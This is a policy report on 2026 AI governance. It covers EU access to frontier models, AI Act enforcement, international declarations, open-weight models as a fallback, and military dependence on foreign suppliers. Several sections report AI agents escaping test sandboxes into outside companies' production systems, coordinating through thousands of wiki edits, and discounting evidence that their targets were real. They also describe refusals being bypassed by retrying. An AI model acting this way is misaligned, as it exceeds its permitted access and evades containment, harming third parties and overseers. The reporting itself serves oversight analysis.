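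In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, but Washington also had to agree. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays a CNBC report, cites sources close to the talks who said the US government at first opposed sharing the model with any foreign government, to protect the American lead. Months of negotiations over the scope of access followed, and the June export order complicated them. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to an anonymous source, neither did the UK's AI testing institute.

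The EU negotiated this access, and it went to an agency that does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. The AI Office has probably had the legal right to examine Mythos 5 since 2 August. The Act's rules apply to models on the EU market, and Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which is sold there. But Mondaq says the Office can evaluate a model when a company's information proves insufficient, so it would normally ask for documents first. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission was still only requesting information. By then, Mythos Preview, the version that caused the alarm in April, had been in use for six months.

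### The break-ins during tests

The earliest known case affected a European website. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left messages for later agents on DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

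During an internal evaluation that began on 9 July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was public by 22 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. Hardwareluxx reports that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected.

Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed the production systems of outside organisations. It announced these on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by September. Meta reported in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, a case Woodward and Rogoyski also note. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered the systems of outside companies during tests, and The Indian Express reported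 that three companies were affected.

Accounts differ on when European authorities learned of the hacks. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Both could be true if the Commission heard shortly before the public and did not pass the news on.

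OpenAI has been inconsistent about filing formal reports. In early September, two months after the activity on the German website ended, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it, but did not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI filed no report about the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later, as a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

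When the Hugging Face break-in happened, the EU could ask OpenAI for information but could not compel it to answer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients of the requests but said the questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

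These requests can show whether a company has sound procedures, but they are a poor way to find incidents it has missed or concealed. Anthropic had to search 140,000 runs to find three break-ins, and a unit of 36 people could not repeat that search across several companies. Outsiders, not OpenAI, documented the activity on the German website. The Office depends on developers to examine their own records honestly, and on people whose systems are damaged to report the damage.

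### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act works like a product safety law, and most of its duties apply when a model is placed on the market. In principle it exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Constantin cites lawyers who think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the break-ins. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official disagrees and argues that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and this affects the EU market.

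Even if the official is right, the Commission could ask questions after a test had gone wrong in a way that affected Europe, but it would have a weak claim to inspect a developer's test environment beforehand, when inspection could still prevent harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

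The exemption makes sense for products that can't harm anyone until a customer has them, but an agent with hacking skills can cause harm as soon as its developer tests it in an environment connected to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the July break-in as a failure of containment. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and had not isolated them properly, and they think the models followed their instructions. They argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how companies run them.

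In its own assessment in September, Anthropic was more critical of the models. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real. If so, better isolation would reduce the number of accidents without removing their cause, and a regulator would need to know how the developer trained the model as well as how it set up the test. The Act gives the AI Office its clearest right to ask such questions only once the model is on sale.

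### The rules in other jurisdictions

Regulators outside the EU had even fewer rules to draw on. By July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and recorded where their searches found none.

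Sixteen of the twenty have rules on at least three of the four matters, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Eleven have at least one provision on each of the four, and only five have more than one on each. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before such models existed. Prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so the authorities usually have to wait until someone has caused harm. Almost none of the bodies that can evaluate models have the power to act on what they find.

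The figures give minor and major duties the same weight, leave out military and national security rules, and show what the texts require but not whether anyone enforces them. They could also change, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample. Still, the pattern fits the summer's events. Most of these rules apply to a bank, hospital or online platform that uses AI, but in the break-ins the developer was running the model itself, in a test abroad.

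The reporting rules also miss smaller warnings. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the European and Californian laws that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the jurisdictions they studied. This matters in cases like the German website, where agents left each other messages through more than 14,000 wiki edits that were trivial individually but not together.

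### Joint statements and the UK's plans

In response to the break-ins, leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister initiated it. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain capabilities.

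The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that American and Chinese officials had met the day before and promised further talks on AI safety. The United States and China, which have authority over nearly all frontier developers, were therefore discussing AI safety separately from the signatories.

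At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways to halt them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm that crosses borders.

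These promises go further than the AI Act by covering a model's whole life cycle, regardless of where the company sells it. But they are much weaker, because the declaration sets no penalty for breaking them. Google and Meta, two of the four companies whose models had entered outsiders' systems, were not among the signatories listed that day.

The UK signed neither text, though its prime minister took part in the Paris meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider how to use legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents. On 12 November the UK agreed with Norway to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

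A British reporting law would entitle the government to information that it now receives through goodwill. It would face the same problem as the EU's law when the incident happens in a Californian laboratory and the victim is an American company. But British lawmakers are starting later, so they can learn from the European experience. They could define how serious an incident must be to require a report, include accidents in testing, and require reports of near misses from any developer that sells in the UK.

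### American pressure and the delayed rules

Dependence could weaken enforcement even where the law is clear. The United States can retaliate on trade, and it threatened to in July after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups had by then urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

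So far the pressure has not visibly stopped the Commission. It announced the Google fine, took up its AI powers on schedule and sent requests to the leading developers within four weeks. But it has used only the mildest of its powers, and Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has gone no further because it fears Washington or because such an investigation takes longer than a few months.

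Europe's need for the models also makes them harder to regulate. The Commission's strongest measure is to restrict a model in the EU, which would cut off European users much as the American order did in June. That threat is not very credible when European hospitals and banks rely on the model, although a fine would avoid this problem. With Mythos, the Commission was also asking for a favour from a company that it was about to start regulating. There is no evidence that it softened its position in return, but a regulator able to test frontier models itself would not have needed to ask.

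The delays in the AI Act are weaker evidence of American influence than they seem. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, Help Net Security reports. It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, even though American developers have the most at stake in them. Slow preparation within Europe partly explains the delays. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcement. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

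The delay still reduces safety, because the postponed rules govern how organisations in Europe use AI, and the authorities can enforce them against companies and public bodies on their own territory regardless of the US government's position.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should concentrate on how AI is used at home. He thinks attempts to shape American development through foreign law were always doubtful and are now untenable. Such rules worked, he says, when mid-level officials negotiated them and few politicians paid attention. Now that AI is a matter of national strategy, a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can quickly enlist the American government against it. He adds that these attempts do harm, because American opponents of AI safety can dismiss it as a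 European import, and because governments use up leverage on a global cause when they could have used it to protect themselves.

The most obvious reply is that the developers have signed the Code. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that companies would follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would be too expensive. They also report the opposite view, that a company can keep the same model worldwide and change only the paperwork, so it is cheap to give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. On the second view, the EU gets better information but not safer models, except where a rule requires a change to the model itself.

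Companies signed the Code before the Commission could fine them, and they may have promised little that they were not already doing, so their signatures do not settle the question. Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is a very effective way of implementing the Act, but he doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became costly, or that the transparency it brings adds much to what California's law, SB 53, already requires.

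The break-ins weaken that last point. SB 53 and the AI Act define reportable incidents differently, so each law can catch cases that the other misses. California also has no duty to protect a German website. When agents used one, the Commission received a report from OpenAI and could ask for more. The EU was also the only middle power in Schwab and colleagues' sample that could have required an evaluation of the model afterwards. Leicht's alternative, rules on how Europeans use AI, would not have covered this case because nobody in Europe was using the agents.

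Leicht's recommendation to invest in defence is better supported. Judging by Anthropic's account in Hardwareluxx, basic security would probably have kept its models out of the three organisations they entered. The EU can pay for defence without giving up its rules on models, although the two compete for money and political attention.

His main prediction, that enforcement will fail when it becomes burdensome, has not yet been tested, because answering a request for documents is a small burden for a frontier developer. A large fine on an American company would test it, as would an order to change a model or keep it off the European market.

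## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models as a fallback

A government that fears another order like the one in June 2026 can turn to open-weight models, because nobody else can switch off a copy running on the government's own machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists further advantages: data stays on the user's own systems, staff can adapt the model to a particular task, and the developer cannot alter or retire the version in use. A regulator can also test the exact model a hospital will run, without asking for access as the EU did with Mythos.

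Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. At list prices, one long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

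Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House's China committee to investigate American companies' use of these models, found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. One of the companies, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has paid none of them, so there is no contract to cancel, but no developer has a duty to repair the model. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for a middle power than foreign closed ones, though still a possible source of dependence.

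### What the user gives up

The developer of a closed model can see how people use it. It can block dangerous requests, ban accounts and strengthen its filters after someone finds a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's machine. The main protection left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often undo it with a little more training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

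In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Around the same time, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. Press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee traced the attack to an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither case shows how many of the attacks would have failed with an older tool.

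South Korea would have faced that attacker whether or not its own ministries ran DeepSeek, because the weights were already public. Adopting an open model therefore adds little to the danger from outsiders. But the ministry hosting the model has to log requests, control access and look for abuse, which a closed developer would otherwise do. Governments that count on Chinese companies to keep publishing weights will also find it harder to ask those companies to hold back a dangerous model.

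The origin of the models is a separate problem. Developers usually publish the weights but not the training data or the code that prepared it, so a buyer cannot check what went into the model. Censorship is one documented effect of a model's origin. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but only lightly in English, so a government that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that security properties may also differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, a possibility that no test can fully rule out.

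Buyers may not know which model a product is built on. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A European ministry that avoided Chinese suppliers could still have bought an American product built on a Chinese model.

Whoever runs an open model must also contain it, because the developer can recommend limits but only the host can enforce them. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the successor to those two models, got out of its test environment and onto the internet through a configuration flaw during cybersecurity tests in Britain. It did no direct harm. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot's own notes on the model warn that it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous,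 and advise users to set explicit limits.

### The joint British and American test

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights afterwards. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open models, but Moonshot said in *Kimi K3* that it trailed the strongest closed models overall. A week after the release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published results on its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

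They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark records how far it gets, from crashing the program, to reading and writing memory it should not touch, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose and take over the target.

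The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it in the spring. Each model started with a foothold inside the network and had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and the strongest American closed models. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder.

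| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind the closed models, but it was the first open-weight model to finish the simulated attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that, when directed to do so and given initial access, it could attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the end, so one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a bank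 with a working security team.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models only with filters like Fable 5's. So a foreign hospital limited to the public version of an American model would lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the table suggests, while an organisation with special access to Mythos would lose a great deal. The results were also preliminary. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations, and its overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

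Both tests measured the ability to attack, and much defensive work is easier. Based on the British government's code-scanning trial, Kimi K3 would probably be adequate for reviewing a department's own software. It would be worse at proving that a flaw is exploitable, which matters to a team with thousands of unrepaired flaws and no other quick way to decide which to fix first.

In a broader test, UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that these results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

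### Stronger open models and Moonshot's filtering

By September, one open-weight model seems to have matched some of Mythos Preview's capabilities. An American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to have models of that class within six to twelve months, and one open model apparently took about three. Ding and Anderson report that Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. For a country that loses access to American models, GLM-5.3 is a much better fallback than Kimi K3. It is also much more useful to attackers, and its publication shortened the time that defenders had to prepare.

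Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October, while keeping its general coding skills. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning environments. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The Next Web gave the predecessor's score as 33 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the ExploitBench results because Moonshot used its own benchmark.

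Filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the filtered model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a modest goal that still allows it to publish anything weaker than the best closed model. Filtering has an advantage over refusal training because users cannot unlock a skill the model never learned, though someone with suitable data could still teach it some of that skill.

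Filtering also makes a model a weaker fallback for defenders, because the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to find and repair it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that nobody else looks at. A ministry that wanted a stronger model for this work would have to train the missing skills back in, under its own controls.

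### American and Chinese pressure on open models

A fallback is useful only if a country can keep it and replace it when it becomes outdated. The United States has begun to restrict Chinese models, though so far mainly within its own government. A Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen of two House committees urged the government on 20 November to ban all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would not stop a Canadian or Japanese ministry from running Kimi K3, but they could affect Canadian or Japanese firms that work on US federal contracts. The chairmen also want the United States to work with allies on the issue.

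In July, after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open models, 179 founders and companies sent a letter of protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that if the United States starts to decide which foreign open models its allies may use, a dependent state's main supplier and its fallback could both be subject to the same government. They recommend that states keep lawfully obtained weights on their own storage, because a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service.

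China could also restrict the supply. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the global top ten on one of several measures. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the training threshold, but Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which a model that size would need a licence only if it was also trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

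The draft exempts weights that are already public, and the ministry has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and the procedures for publishing models abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The registration requirement is already in force, but its scope was still unsettled on 20 November, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains.

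The exemptions are less reassuring for a government looking for a fallback. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model as an online service, but companies would need a licence to release the weights. If Beijing refused licences, foreign users would have to rely on those online services, the kind of dependence they had turned to open models to avoid. Some companies are already restricting what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release.

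American policy may slow the next generation more than Chinese policy does. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences that limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas. People cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. They also say that American developers' measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, have helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. But to the extent that Chinese companies do rely on distillation, the quality of the fallback depends partly on the closed American models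 it is meant to replace.

### What the fallback costs

Downloading and storing the weights costs almost nothing, but running them is expensive because Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that nationally controlled machines serving open or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which they offer as an order of magnitude, not a budget. Smaller models would cost less to run. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in November, has 750 billion parameters, about a quarter of Kimi K3's size, and Zhipu says it matches models with two to three trillion. It also falls below the size threshold in the Chinese draft.

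This spending would let a hospital network or tax office switch to a domestic model and keep working if another order like the one in June arrived, and no foreign company would see its data. The state would still need imported chips, and new weights every few months to stay close to the frontier. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's licence puts no conditions on internal use but requires large businesses that host models for others to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A government that asked a commercial cloud company to run the service for its hospitals might therefore need Moonshot's consent.

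National fine-tuned models are cheaper, at single-digit millions of dollars each by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. Fine-tuning means training an existing open model further on extra data, here in a national language or a field such as local law. It gives a country a model that serves needs the large developers neglect, but it does not make the country independent, because the model inherits the original's weaknesses and becomes outdated with it. Britain is going further, with a group of British firms building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The group expects to release the model in late 2026. The government has also committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

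Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus one open-weight model. For security-critical work, they want organisations to practise switching from the closed service to the domestic one regularly. They do not estimate the cost of this practice, which is probably mostly staff time. DoorDash, one of the companies in the congressional investigation, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, according to IANS. An organisation that started planning its switch on the day of an order like June's could still be working on it long after the original service had returned. In a longer cut-off, it would spend the first months without the original service or a replacement.

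Rehearsal would also show which tasks the fallback does badly, while there is still time to find an alternative. Domestic hosting would not replace the strongest models, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments also negotiate access to them in advance, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation and exemptions for allies.

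## Foreign AI in the armed forces of middle powers

An army can lose its AI system during an operation, when there is no time to switch, whereas a hospital can usually fall back on an older model while it looks for a replacement. Tech Policy Press argues that the buyer inherits the developer's training data and design assumptions, and may never learn what the developer designed the system to prioritise or refuse. The supplier also writes the terms of use, controls the updates and can often interrupt the service.

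### What a buyer can inspect

According to Tech Policy Press, when France sold Rafale fighter jets to India, it kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. Source code would reveal less about an AI system than about conventional software, because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from trained weights that nobody can read line by line. The buyer has to test the system to learn how it behaves, which requires access, realistic data and the right to repeat the tests after each update.

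It is hard to find out whether armies get testing and audit rights. In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence signed its first contract with Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining military data and planning operations. The contract was worth £75 million, Morning Star reports, and a £1.5 billion investment deal followed in September 2025. Press accounts of these deals give the sums but not the testing or audit rights. The ministry may have negotiated good ones, but outsiders can't check. Palantir's defenders say the software can run in independent data centres and some public authorities have been able to review the source code.

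The Swiss army decided against Palantir. An internal report quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts* warned that the American government and its intelligence services might gain access to sensitive data. The Swiss defence department later called this a precautionary assessment. The worry has a legal basis, since the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, as Chatham House explains. The warning was about secrecy, and keeping data secret does not stop a system from picking the wrong target.

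### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones depend on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, much as a user of a closed AI model depends on the developer's servers. Starlink is not an AI system, but its interruptions are better documented than those of any military AI service.

In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives approached the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", Fortune (2023) reported. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's, according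 to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. But Euromaidan Press' *UP* reports that witnesses told the news site Ukrainska Pravda that SpaceX had deliberately switched off a working service.

The safeguard a buyer needs depends on which account is true. If Musk's is, Ukrainian planners were wrong about where their service worked, and an accurate coverage map would have prevented the mistake. If the witnesses' is, the supplier withdrew the service during an attack, and only a second network would have helped.

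The evidence of a shutdown elsewhere that month is stronger. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that around 30 September Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. Witnesses disagree on whether the outage lasted hours or days, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error.

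The three sources thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons, and some senior American officials shared that fear. If the fear was justified, the shutdown may have prevented a nuclear attack, which would have been far worse than the failed encirclement. But Ukraine, whose soldiers suffered the consequences, had no part in the decision.

The most recent interruption involved Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Overnight on 13 October 2026, terminals travelling faster than about 160 km/h lost their connection without warning. Ukrainian troops cancelled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The speed limit also hampered the interception of Russian attack drones. It ended on 24 October. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the cut-off had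 caused Ukrainian deaths, according to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026).

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the Starshield limit. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits, and the administration denied interfering. Asked who had ordered it, President Trump said, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know", according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026). Reuters traced the order to inside the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). But Musk did say that SpaceX had restricted the civilian Starlink service because Ukraine was using it for drone strikes, in breach of its terms. Ukrainian officials replied that civilian terminals in Ukraine already stopped working above 70 to 90 km/h, which is too slow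 for such strikes.

The limit came shortly after Trump had pressed Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether the two were connected.

Four months earlier, Tech Policy Press had warned of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier's government slows a service, quietly lowers a model's accuracy or withdraws the best version, in a way the company can plausibly deny. The October limit came close to this. Troops noticed it at once because their connections dropped, but a slightly less accurate targeting model could go unnoticed for months. No supplier is known to have secretly lowered the accuracy of a model used by an ally's army. Regular testing is the main way an army could detect it.

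### Satellite images and data centres in the Iran war

Military AI also needs data, and one important source became unavailable in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company that sells satellite images, first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it announced that it would indefinitely withhold images dating back to 9 March, which it expected to do until the war ended, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do the same, Shakil (2026) reported. Tech Policy Press attributes the request specifically to the White House. Vantor, another large American provider, also restricted its images, under its own long-standing access controls, according to New Space Economy's *Satellite Imagery Blackout*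 (2026).

The government had a plausible safety reason, because fresh images help an enemy aim. But one expert told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay already solved that problem, and suspected the government wanted to hide embarrassing pictures. Planet still released some images case by case, such as for urgent and mission-critical needs, so allied armies may have kept some access. But they would have needed American approval even for pictures of a war on their own borders.

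In the same war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March. Tech Policy Press describes hits in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, but Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region went offline, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month.

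The services known to have failed after the strikes were civilian: banking, payments, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The American military also uses Amazon's cloud for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

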